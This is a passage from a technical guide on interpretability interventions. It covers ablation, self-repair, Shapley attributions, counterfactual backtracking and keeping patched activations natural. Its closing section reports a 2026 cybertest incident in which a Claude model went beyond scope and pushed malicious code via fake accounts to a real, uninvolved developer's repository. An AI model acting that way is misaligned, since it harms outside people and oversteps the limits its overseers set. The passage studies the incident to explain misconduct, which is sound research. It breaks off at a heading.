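Self-repair may also happen on natural inputs, or it may happen only because the ablation put the network into an unnatural state. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair serves a function in models. After finding the effect of rescaling, they warned that many cases could be uninteresting side effects of pushing the model off distribution. Several kinds of evidence help distinguish the two explanations.

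The most direct check is whether the backup does the same job in natural states. In the indirect object task, some heads copy the right name mainly when the usual name movers are missing. Rushing and Nanda observed these backup heads copying names on ordinary text, without any ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a 2026 study of the same heads, found that in the intact model they give the right name 0.19 of their attention on average, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Rushing and Nanda also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. This second experiment is weaker evidence because it amounts to zero ablating every component in between.

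A researcher can also weaken the first component gradually. The backup's output should stay flat and then jump if the backup switches on only in unnatural states, but change steadily if it always responds to the first component. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose in nearly equal steps, to 15% above normal.

Ahmad and colleagues ran a more detailed test on four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those contributed more to the original verdict as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three steps predicted the responses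 at two further steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

One neuron in Mistral-7B shows how this can look like repair. According to its fitted line, it lowers the right answer's lead by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the main neurons are at the midpoint, and by almost nothing when they have their opposite values. Ablating the main neurons to the midpoint would therefore register as 0.40 of repair, although this neuron still lowers the lead, only by less than before.

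Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases opposition that was already present. Their evidence is good for the components they tested, but they chose components whose output weights favor or suppress words about truth, and they accept that other components may activate only under ablation. They fitted and checked the lines using values within the main neurons' natural range, but the rest of the network was still processing the original statement, so the whole state was not natural. When they pushed the neurons well beyond that range, the responses leveled off and the lines no longer held for most components.

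We can test whether rescaling is responsible by holding the normalization factors at their values from the intact network. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this, 81% of the growth in the backup heads' importance remained. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to rescaling. Their figure doesn't contradict the estimate of 30%, because swapping in an opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector as deletion does.

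So the evidence favors a normal function for the name-copying heads. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many components work by reducing the error that earlier ones leave, so a later head completes an unfinished task. They also note that some heads, including those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have backups.

### What would have happened without the component

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference on the indirect object task was 2.57. The measured contribution of the three main name movers depends on what else the researcher holds at its original value:

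| Held fixed while the name movers are zero ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 |
| The eight known backup heads | 0.85 |
| All other heads and MLPs, and the normalization | 2.52 |

If something had disabled the name movers during this run, the model would still have preferred the right name almost as strongly. That is the correct answer to the interventional question for zero ablation, whereas the 2.52 measures what the name movers contributed when nobody interfered. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the original component or to those that compensate for it, and suggest using the theory of actual causality to decide. We can apply that theory by holding the backups at their original values, just as we held fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

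The first row predicts behavior on natural inputs with inactive name movers only if the backups also take over on those inputs. If the backups take over in reaction to unnatural values, the null result applies only to the altered state. To learn what ordinarily happens, a researcher has to find natural inputs where the name movers are inactive and check which heads copy the name.

### Ablating components together

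Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by testing each component twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a set of main components that the researcher supplies. A candidate's score is

size of its effect with the main set ablated − size of its effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. In the OR network, ablating h2 has no effect while h1 is intact, so single ablation cannot distinguish h2 from an unused component. Once h1 is set to 0, ablating h2 changes the output, so h2 gets a positive score. Ablating an unused component has no effect in either case, so it scores 0.

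*Conditional Co-Ablation* took the three name movers as given and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. The discovery score below is the probability that a randomly chosen known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a known backup, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
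| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random normal values | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage over single ablation depends on the main set but not on the replacement value. When the researchers supplied other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for their effect on the output, the average score was about 0.40. A high score does not guarantee a reliable shortlist, since with zero ablation only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads.

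The test is also partly circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. To address this, the researchers made a second list of five heads using only measurements from the intact model, and the method scored 0.983 on it. Evidence from other kinds of heads is much weaker. Across twelve tests, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was 0.12.

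Slightly more than half of the compensation from heads came from outside the known backups. After the name movers were ablated, the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, while that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39.

Ablating the name movers and backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven single effects, 0.67. Joint ablation can reveal redundancy, but it usually moves the network further from natural states. Each replacement removes one more component's dependence on the original prompt, while the remaining components still carry information about it. If eleven ablations each move the residual stream by the same distance in unrelated directions, together they move it about 3.3 times as far as one does. In the resampling version, each head receives a value from its own randomly drawn prompt and position, so the replaced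 heads are also inconsistent with one another.

Some of the damage from a joint ablation may therefore come from these conflicts. Random sets of the same size had joint effects close to the sum of their single effects, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the 1.30. This control is less informative about conflicts specific to heads that share a task.

Replacing components together can also return the network to a natural state. In the OR network, for example, setting both h1 and h2 to 0 does this for the output stage.

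## Decide whether the altered state must be a natural one

Setting h1 and h2 to 0 together returns the network to a natural state, but it can't show which of them the output depends on. The best argument for accepting unnatural states is that researchers need them to separate the effects of two components whose values always match in natural states.

Suppose h1 and h2 again copy an input x that is 0 or 1, but the output is h1 alone. On x = 1, setting h2 to 0 leaves the output at 1, which is the right result because the output does not depend on h2. A researcher who insists on a natural state has to set h1 to 0 as well. The output then falls to 0, which makes h2 appear to matter.

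One such test is not enough, because a network that outputs 1 when either component is 1 would pass it too. The table compares four networks that differ only in how they compute the output.

| h1 | h2 | Natural state? | h1 alone | h2 alone | h1 or h2 | h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

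The four networks agree in both natural states, so experiments confined to those states can't distinguish them, but testing both unnatural states can. Grant and colleagues warn about unnatural states but accept that a researcher may want to create one, for example to check that a direction has no effect on the output.

### How to credit an input that the model ignores

Researchers first debated this question for model inputs, such as a person's age and income or the pixels of an image. Feature attribution divides the credit for a prediction among these inputs, or features. A common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

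To compute the expected output, the researcher has to fill in the features still hidden. For interventional Shapley values, the researcher draws them from the whole dataset, whatever the revealed features are, while for conditional Shapley values, the researcher draws them only from cases that match the revealed features.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two on a model with the same structure as the network above. Its two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model outputs the first feature. On the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0.5 before either feature is set and 1 after both are, so there is 0.5 to divide between the features.

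- With interventional values, revealing the first feature raises the expected output to 1, and revealing the second changes nothing. The credits are 0.5 and 0.
- With conditional values, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output to 1, because it also gives away the other. Each feature gets 0.25.

Conditional values therefore give half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues attribute this mistake to confusing a property in the world with the number entered into a program. Age and income may be related in the world, but a user can enter any income with any age. The entered numbers cause the output, so the effect of one number is the effect of setting it independently of the others.

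Janzing and colleagues also criticized SHAP, a popular software package. Its theory used conditional values, but its code approximated them with interventional ones. They conclude that the interventional values were the right ones to use, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

### The case for realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region where realistic inputs lie. Combining features from different cases usually produces an input outside this region, where the model was not trained and its behavior is uncontrolled.

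In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then fine-tuned a second version with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero in the second version, while the conditional values were similar for both. They conclude that interventional values can hide a bias.

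The zero still correctly shows that the second version does not respond to the sex input. But an auditor looking for discrimination also needs to know that this version can get nearly the same information from other inputs related to sex.

Another experiment used artificial data with 20 features. In ordinary cases, all 20 are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five are readings of the opposite value. A trained detector identified every outlier. A correct explanation should give those five features the most credit. Interventional values didn't give them the most credit for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often.

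Frye and colleagues blame the poor explanations on the detector's uncontrolled behavior off the data manifold, but they also point out that splicing creates new outliers. A detector that flags a spliced case is working properly. The interventional values explained this case poorly because they measured how the detector responds to every possible mismatch, when the question was what sets this case apart from real ones.

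### What later work has settled

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines which values suit which purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues modeled the risk that borrowers would default, then moved each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by interventional values. The test favors those values by design, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly how much moving that feature to its average changes the prediction.

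In a second test, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to pick only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values spread credit across each group, so they recovered more of the 40 genes. The researchers recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the process that generated the data.

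*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone can manipulate both on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley explanations by changing a model only where data are rare.

Two of the three researchers who had argued for interventional values later proposed a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) intervenes on features but discards combinations outside a chosen realistic region. The paper tests this on a function that uses only the first of two features, which have a correlation of 0.85. Interventional values never ranked the unused feature above the used one, while the compromise did so for 4% of inputs and conditional values for more than 30%.

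They then changed the function only outside a region chosen to hold 99.9% of the data. Interventional values ranked the second feature higher for over half of the inputs, while the compromise did so for about 10%. But the altered function does use the second feature outside that region, so the interventional values are wrong only as a description of the function inside it.

The compromise works only if the features sometimes differ. If two features are always equal, the only realistic combinations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the unused feature gets 0.25, as it does with conditional values.

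*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents interventional and conditional values as answers to different questions. Interventional values measure how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to take another value, while conditional values measure how the expected prediction changes when we observe a feature. Researchers still disagree about which question matters in areas such as financial risk, but few of the disputed cases result from a mathematical error.

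### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing information from an input raises the same problem as ablation. If a model does worse on an image with missing pixels, it may have lost information it needed, or it may never have seen such an image. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separate these explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by removing the same share of pixels from the training images and training a new model from scratch on the altered images.

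Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average color reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and its partial loss explains at most about 13 of the 76 points by which accuracy fell.

Retraining also changed the results for three widely used methods of finding important pixels. The methods seemed to work on the original model. After retraining, however, the model did no worse without the pixels they ranked highest than without randomly chosen pixels.

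Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is removed. If we deleted h1 from the network that outputs h1 alone and then retrained it, the new network would use h2 and make no errors. This result would correctly show that the task does not require h1, even though the original network used only h1.

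Frye and colleagues provide evidence that retraining measures what the data contain. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) later found another weakness. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, they showed that the shape of the removed area can itself reveal what was in the picture, and they proposed a test that corrects for this and needs no retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, then blurred the maps of important pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but one kind improved the average retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on the newer test in 78 of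 81.

Removing pixels in compact blocks improves the scores. Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds without using any information about the model. Accuracy after retraining was 62% when they removed pixels at random, but 5% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area.

### Training a model to expect missing inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the argument for retraining. They argue that when someone replaces a feature and a trained model's confidence drops, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop. The model might have reacted differently if it had seen such inputs in training, but then "we would be talking about a different model".

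Hase and colleagues also argue that unnatural inputs produce "socially misaligned" explanations, which convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but its response to inputs unlike any in training depends heavily on its random starting weights and on design choices. Suppose a model learns to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token. The model never saw that token while learning the task, so the data did not determine its answer.

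Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training example with at least half of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When the researchers later removed words at random, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

The explanations also changed. One standard score measures how far a model's confidence falls when the supposedly important words are removed. With the same search method, this score was up to 24 points lower for the new models, so part of the original score came from the original models' lack of training on text with missing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports similar training with no loss of performance, though it could take twice as long or somewhat more and was unstable on two tasks.

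### From inputs to activations

Janzing and colleagues' argument applies fully to activations, because later layers respond to whatever value they receive, just as a program responds to whatever number a user enters. The argument also affects how to ablate several components at once. Interventional values break the link between the revealed and hidden features but keep the hidden features' relations to one another. Taking all the replacement values from the same input does the equivalent in a network.

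*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each hidden feature separately, which makes impossible combinations more common. The analysts in that study still rated this variant the clearest, so an explanation that people find clear may rest on very unnatural states.

Conditional values work much less well inside a network. Every activation is a function of the input, and its exact value often occurs on only one recorded input. Yeh and colleagues discuss the same problem for features. If each feature's value is unique in the dataset, revealing any one identifies the case and therefore the output, so all features get equal credit. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had a different output on every recorded prompt, each head would get 1/144 of the credit, even if later layers ignored it. Grouping similar values would avoid this, but the researcher would have to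 decide which differences count.

Frye and colleagues want models that behave alike on real inputs to receive the same explanation. That suits someone auditing decisions, but mechanistic interpretability researchers have to tell such models apart.

Their warning about uncontrolled behavior still applies, because an unnatural state can activate a hidden pathway.

Hase and colleagues' concern about random starting weights applies here too, because ordinary training does not teach a network how to respond when a head's output is missing. A researcher with several copies of a model trained from different starting weights can check whether a general finding holds in all of them. If the copies behave alike on real inputs but differently under ablation, the finding may have little to do with what they learned in training.

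Retraining does not help explain an existing network because it replaces the mechanism under study. Training with random ablations from the start would include the altered states in training, but it would produce a new network.

### A rule for choosing

Whether the state must be natural depends on which of the three questions from the start of the inquiry the researcher is asking:

- **What does the component do?** The state need not be natural, and when components always agree it can't be. The researcher should set each component separately, in both directions and within its usual range. If an effect appears only in unnatural states, it shows that a connection exists, but a claim that the connection matters in ordinary use needs further evidence.
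- **Could the model manage without it?** The state should match the removal in question, so zero ablation suits an engineer who plans to delete a head. *Thinking Sparks!*, which relies on it, accepts that means or matched inputs are often better for reconstructing a circuit. If the engineer plans to retrain after the deletion, the test should include retraining.
- **What would have happened on this occasion?** If the question is about the ordinary course of events, the state must be natural, or close enough that the difference does not affect the answer. The researcher can run another input or use a method that keeps the intervention within natural states. When h1 and h2 always change together, the result belongs to the pair, and no natural state can divide the credit between them.

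## Keep the intervention within natural states

The surest way to keep a network in natural states is to change the prompt instead of the activations. Several newer methods overwrite activations but keep them close to natural states. These methods range from applying a rule about what else has to change to using a second neural network trained on a billion activations. All these methods can change more than the value the researcher chose, which makes it harder to say what caused the effect.

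### Change the input and run the network untouched

As in token replacement, the researcher writes a second prompt that changes the supposed cause and as little else as possible, then compares the two outputs. Only the prompt can be unusual, for example if the new word makes the sentence rare in the reference distribution.

Backtracking suits diagnosis, which von Kügelgen and colleagues name as one of its important uses. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a wrong answer can look for the smallest change to the prompt that would have led to the right answer.

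If the question starts from an activation, the researcher can search recorded runs for prompts that produce the desired value. For example, to learn what the model does when the name mover heads are inactive, the researcher collects prompts on which they are inactive and keeps those most similar to the original. Exact matches are almost impossible in a transformer, so the researcher must decide how close a match needs to be.

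The larger problem is that whatever makes the heads inactive may also change the answer independently of them. The comparison is then like predicting a storm from a low barometer reading. It correctly describes what happens when the heads are inactive, but it does not show that their inactivity causes the change in the answer.

### Backtrack only as far as necessary

An intervention leaves the causes of the variable it changes as they were, while full backtracking may change all of them. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and a passenger named Tom falls and injures Jerry. Jerry would have been unhurt if Tom had stood still, but almost nobody stands still when a bus brakes suddenly. Hao and colleagues therefore suppose instead that the bus slowed gradually, so Tom stayed on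 his feet.

They write do(A = a\*) for an ordinary intervention and change(A = a\*) for the looser request that A should have the value a\*. To carry out the request, they solve an optimization problem:

minimize D(an(A), an(A)\*) subject to A = a\* and g(an(A)\*) > ε

Here an(A) contains the actual values of A and everything upstream of it, and an(A)\* contains their counterfactual values. D measures the total change by putting all variables on the same scale and adding up their absolute changes, which favors changing only a few of them. The function g measures naturalness, and ε is the minimum naturalness the researcher will accept. Once the solution is known, the method sets A and any changed causes to their new values and computes the consequences as usual.

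To calculate g, the researcher scores how ordinary each variable's value is, given its direct causes, and takes the lowest score. Hao and colleagues suggest three possible scores, one of which is the probability of a value at least as far out in the same tail of the distribution.

Suppose the bus's braking strength x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Tom's sway is a = x + u, where u stands for all other influences and is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On this occasion x = 2 and u = 0, so a = 2. What would have happened if a had been 0?

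- With an intervention, x stays at 2. For Tom to stay upright without interference, u would have to be −2, four standard deviations below its average.
- With ε = 0.01, u can be at most 2.33 standard deviations from its average, or about −1.16. The braking strength therefore has to fall to 1.16.
- With full backtracking that minimizes the squared changes in x and u, each measured in its own standard deviations, the braking strength falls to 0.4.

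Hao and colleagues limit backtracking partly because they learn the mechanisms from data, and a learned model can be badly wrong about situations the data do not cover. They report better predictions than with ordinary interventions on simulated and real data. This advantage does not apply to a trained network, because the researcher has its exact equations and can compute the result of any intervention. Their other reason, which does apply to networks, is that asking what would have happened if Tom had done something nearly impossible may be irrelevant or even misleading when deciding whether he is to blame.

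Transformers also lack the randomness that makes partial backtracking possible. An activation's causes determine its value, so any other value fails the naturalness test, and the rule requires backtracking all the way to a different prompt.

A researcher can make partial backtracking possible by modeling only some activations and treating the influence of the others as noise, but the result then depends on which activations the researcher leaves out. Taking the lowest score also makes the test lenient when there are many variables. Ten independent variables pass if each is just inside the 1% limit, although the chance of ten values that extreme is about 1 in 10²⁰.

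### Pull the altered state toward an average

Grant and colleagues build naturalness into distributed alignment search, the method that learns which direction to patch. For each patched state ĥ, they collect natural states in which the proposed algorithm's variables already have the values the patch should produce. The average of these states is the target, h_CL. They then penalize the search according to the counterfactual latent loss:

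L_CL = ½|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term grows with the distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total training objective adds ε·L_CL to the usual objective, which rewards the intended output, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. The network's own weights do not change. The search favors directions whose patched states land near the target.

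Grant and colleagues first added the penalty to an existing experiment with a Llama-based language model. With small values of ε, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones, and the patches produced the intended answers as often as before.

They developed a second version that compares only the parts of the activation that hold the algorithm's variables. They tested it on artificial activations of 18 numbers, two of which carried information. Before noise was added, one of these had two possible values and the other had five, which made ten classes that a small network learned to recognize. The remaining 16 numbers were pure noise.

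Searching for the intended output gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 between patched and natural states. Searching with the new penalty alone reduced the distance to 0.007. Accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 99.7% and 99.9%. These distances cover only the two informative numbers, so we can't tell from them whether the other 16 stayed natural.

Besides achieving a smaller distance, the second search has the advantage of using only the positions of natural states, not the network's outputs. It therefore could not reward a hidden pathway for producing the intended answer, so the high accuracy is a separate test of the result. The learned directions also worked better on a group of classes that the search had not used. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the settings were narrow and simple, and that the penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike.

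The main weakness is that the target is an average. In the artificial data, each combination of values formed one cluster, so its average was close to real examples. In the four-input network from Grant and colleagues' own paper, class A has two separate natural states, and the network does not assign their average to class A. We can compute the loss for that network, where lower is better:

| State | Inputs | Loss |
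|---|---|---|
| Average of A1 and A2, the target | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | −0.50 |
| B1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.34 |
| A1, natural | (1, 0, 1, 0) | −0.18 |
| A2, natural | (0, 1, 1, 0) | −0.18 |

The patched B1, which works only through a hidden pathway, scores better than either natural class-A state. Using the nearest natural state as the target instead of the average would avoid this.

The method also needs natural examples of every combination it is supposed to produce. The artificial data contained all ten combinations. But when two variables always agree, the method has no natural states to average for the cases where they disagree.

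### Move along a fitted curve

Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the center, where it is roughly equally far from every day. Moving around the edge passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B:

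1. They ran prompts such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activations at layer 28.
2. They reduced each activation to the 64 directions in which the activations varied most.
3. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer.
4. They fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages.
5. They overwrote the model's activation with 50 successive points along the curve, or with 50 points along a straight line between the same two averages.

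Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through neighboring days in order, without the jumps that the straight line caused. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. They then added up the distance between the altered outputs and that curve over the whole path, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

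| Task | Fitted curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight-line totals are about 2.8 times as high as those for the fitted curve. The curve therefore produces much more natural outputs, but not perfectly natural ones.

In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. In all four tasks, the resulting activations followed the curve better than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.47 and 0.78, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. This is good evidence that the curve reflects something the later layers use, though agreement was weak in the ages task.

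Moving activations along a straight line can also change a variable that the researcher wanted to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. The researchers then took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them halfway toward the average activations for lists with a mean of 700. Both sets of lists had a standard deviation of 100.

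The predicted mean moved toward 500, as intended, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Moving along a fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. The researchers could check the intervention by comparing it with the model's predictions for a list that actually had a mean of 500, with no intervention.

A wide spread can also occur naturally. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions temporarily became more spread out. The straight-line result is therefore better evidence that the intervention changed two variables than that it produced a spread no prompt could cause.

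To fit a curve, the researcher must know how the values of a concept are ordered, as with days or ages. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to concepts such as refusal or sycophancy. The curves also pass through averages, which carries the same risk as the counterfactual latent loss, and the points between those averages are guesses. In the weekday task, for example, no prompt has an answer between Monday and Tuesday. A point on the curve also cannot carry details of a particular prompt, because the researchers insert the same point into every prompt they test.

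### Rebuild the activation with a diffusion model

A generative model can learn which activations are natural without a list of concepts or an ordering. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models for this purpose in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. Diffusion models are best known for generating images by starting with noise and gradually removing it.

The diffusion model was trained on one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a language model as it processed web text. Each activation z was mixed with random noise to give (1 − t)z + t·noise, where t is between 0 and 1. Given the mixture and t, the diffusion model learned to predict the noise minus z. Subtracting t times this difference from the mixture recovers z.

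To correct an altered activation, Luo and colleagues proceed in three stages:

1. **Edit.** They add a steering vector to the activation, then put the result on the scale used in training.
2. **Add noise.** They mix the edited activation with an equal weight of random noise, so t = 0.5.
3. **Denoise.** The diffusion model removes the noise in about 20 small steps. They restore the original scale, and the language model continues from there.

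The noise hides the finer details of the edited activation, and the diffusion model fills in details typical of natural activations. More noise allows larger corrections but destroys more of the original information.

Luo and colleagues tested how natural the results were using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. Two samples of real activations differ slightly, so even fully natural results would not score zero. The researchers compared the diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder on this distance and on how much each one's reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions.

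| Measurement | Diffusion model | Sparse autoencoder | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 1-billion-parameter model | 0.53 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| Fréchet distance, 8-billion-parameter model | 5.93 | 6.91 | 2.60 |
| Increase in prediction loss, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.051 | 0.198 | 0 |

The diffusion model had the harder task in the first two rows, because it started from pure noise while the autoencoder started from real activations. Its advantage was large on the smaller language model but modest on the larger one. The best result on the smaller model required a diffusion model with 3.3 billion parameters, more than the language model itself has.

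For the last row, the researchers added noise to unedited activations and then removed it, so the increase of 0.051 is damage caused by the correction itself.

In steering experiments, the correction made the intended concept stronger at the same level of fluency, as judged by another language model. It helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. These results support using the correction to control models, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether it makes ablation or patching more reliable.

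### Matching statistics and missing context

A low Fréchet distance does not guarantee that activations are natural. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated random vectors from a normal distribution with the same average and covariance as natural activations, which would give them a very low Fréchet distance. But these vectors shrank at many layers, whereas natural activations usually grow longer as they pass through a layer.

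This difference was enough to distinguish natural activations from synthetic ones. At the best layer, the probability of correctly ranking a randomly chosen natural activation against a synthetic one was 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in a Llama model and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. A researcher could apply the same test to activations from a diffusion model.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that the synthetic activations gradually began to grow at the natural rate over successive layers, which they interpret as error correction by the language model. A check several layers after an ablation may therefore find nothing wrong, even though the layers in between processed an unnatural state.

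The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues has a more basic limitation. It processes one token's activation at a time, without the rest of the text, so it can assess only whether an activation is natural in some context. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt. The activation is natural by itself, so the diffusion model has no basis for changing it. But activations at later positions may already contain information about the Colosseum, and later layers will receive that information along with the copied activation. Causal scrubbing has the same problem when it combines natural values from different inputs.

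Luo and colleagues suggest modeling several tokens together, or giving the diffusion model the original activation as an additional input. The added context would help the model detect conflicts, but a perfect model given the whole prompt would undo every edit, because the prompt fixes every activation and only the original value would count as natural. The researcher therefore has to decide which parts of the context may change along with the edited activation, as Hao and colleagues' rule also requires.

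### What the correction does to the causal claim

If a correction changes other variables, the effect can no longer be attributed to the edited variable alone. This problem can be serious, as in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, whose natural states have the form (t, 0, t) and whose output is 2h₂ + h₃.

If we start from the state (1, 0, 1), whose output is 1, and patch in values from (5, 0, 5), we can make the result natural in two ways. We can move it to the nearest natural state, which is roughly what the diffusion model is meant to do, or keep the patched values fixed and adjust the rest, as Hao and colleagues require.

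| Patched part | Output without correction | Output at the nearest natural state | Output with the patched value fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, disconnected | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| h₃, the real carrier | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Moving to the nearest natural state gives (3, 0, 3) whether we patch h₁ or h₃, so the disconnected neuron appears to matter exactly as much as the real carrier. This correction also moves h₃ away from the value we wanted to test. If we instead keep the patched value fixed, all three patches lead to (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

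The correction closes the hidden pathway. In the last row, moving to the nearest natural state returns h₂ to 0, and the output falls from 5 to 2. But the remaining increase of 1 comes from h₃, which the patch did not change.

Conditional Shapley values have the same problem with correlated features. The corrected results accurately describe what happens when the input changes in the ordinary way, since h₁ is 5 only when h₃ is 5 too. They do not show which neuron the output depends on.

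A few additional runs can show how much the correction contributes:

- Apply the correction to the unedited state and measure its effect. Luo and colleagues' figure of 0.051 shows that this effect may not be zero.
- Check whether the edited variable still has the intended value after the correction.
- Record which other variables moved, and by how much compared with their usual variation.
- Return the edited variable to its original value, leave the other corrected values in place, and see whether the effect remains.

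The last run, which returns the patched unit to 1, is the most informative. If h₁ was patched and the state was then corrected to (5, 0, 5), returning h₁ to 1 leaves the output at 5, so h₁ was not responsible. If h₃ was patched instead, returning it to 1 brings the output back to 1. But these runs put the network in the states (1, 0, 5) and (5, 0, 1), which no input produces.

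## Use an intervention to explain a model's misconduct

After a model misbehaves, investigators often want to know what it would have done if it had believed something else. They can change the evidence in its prompt and run it again, which keeps the network in natural states. They can also overwrite the activations that seem to represent the belief.

### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tested how well AI models could break into computer networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organizations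 in 9 of 43 runs.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 targeted the repository of a developer with no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval, but never got it. The model had called its targets "personas", so one obvious explanation is that it attacked because it thought the developer was a simulated part of the exercise.

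### Replay the episode with different evidence

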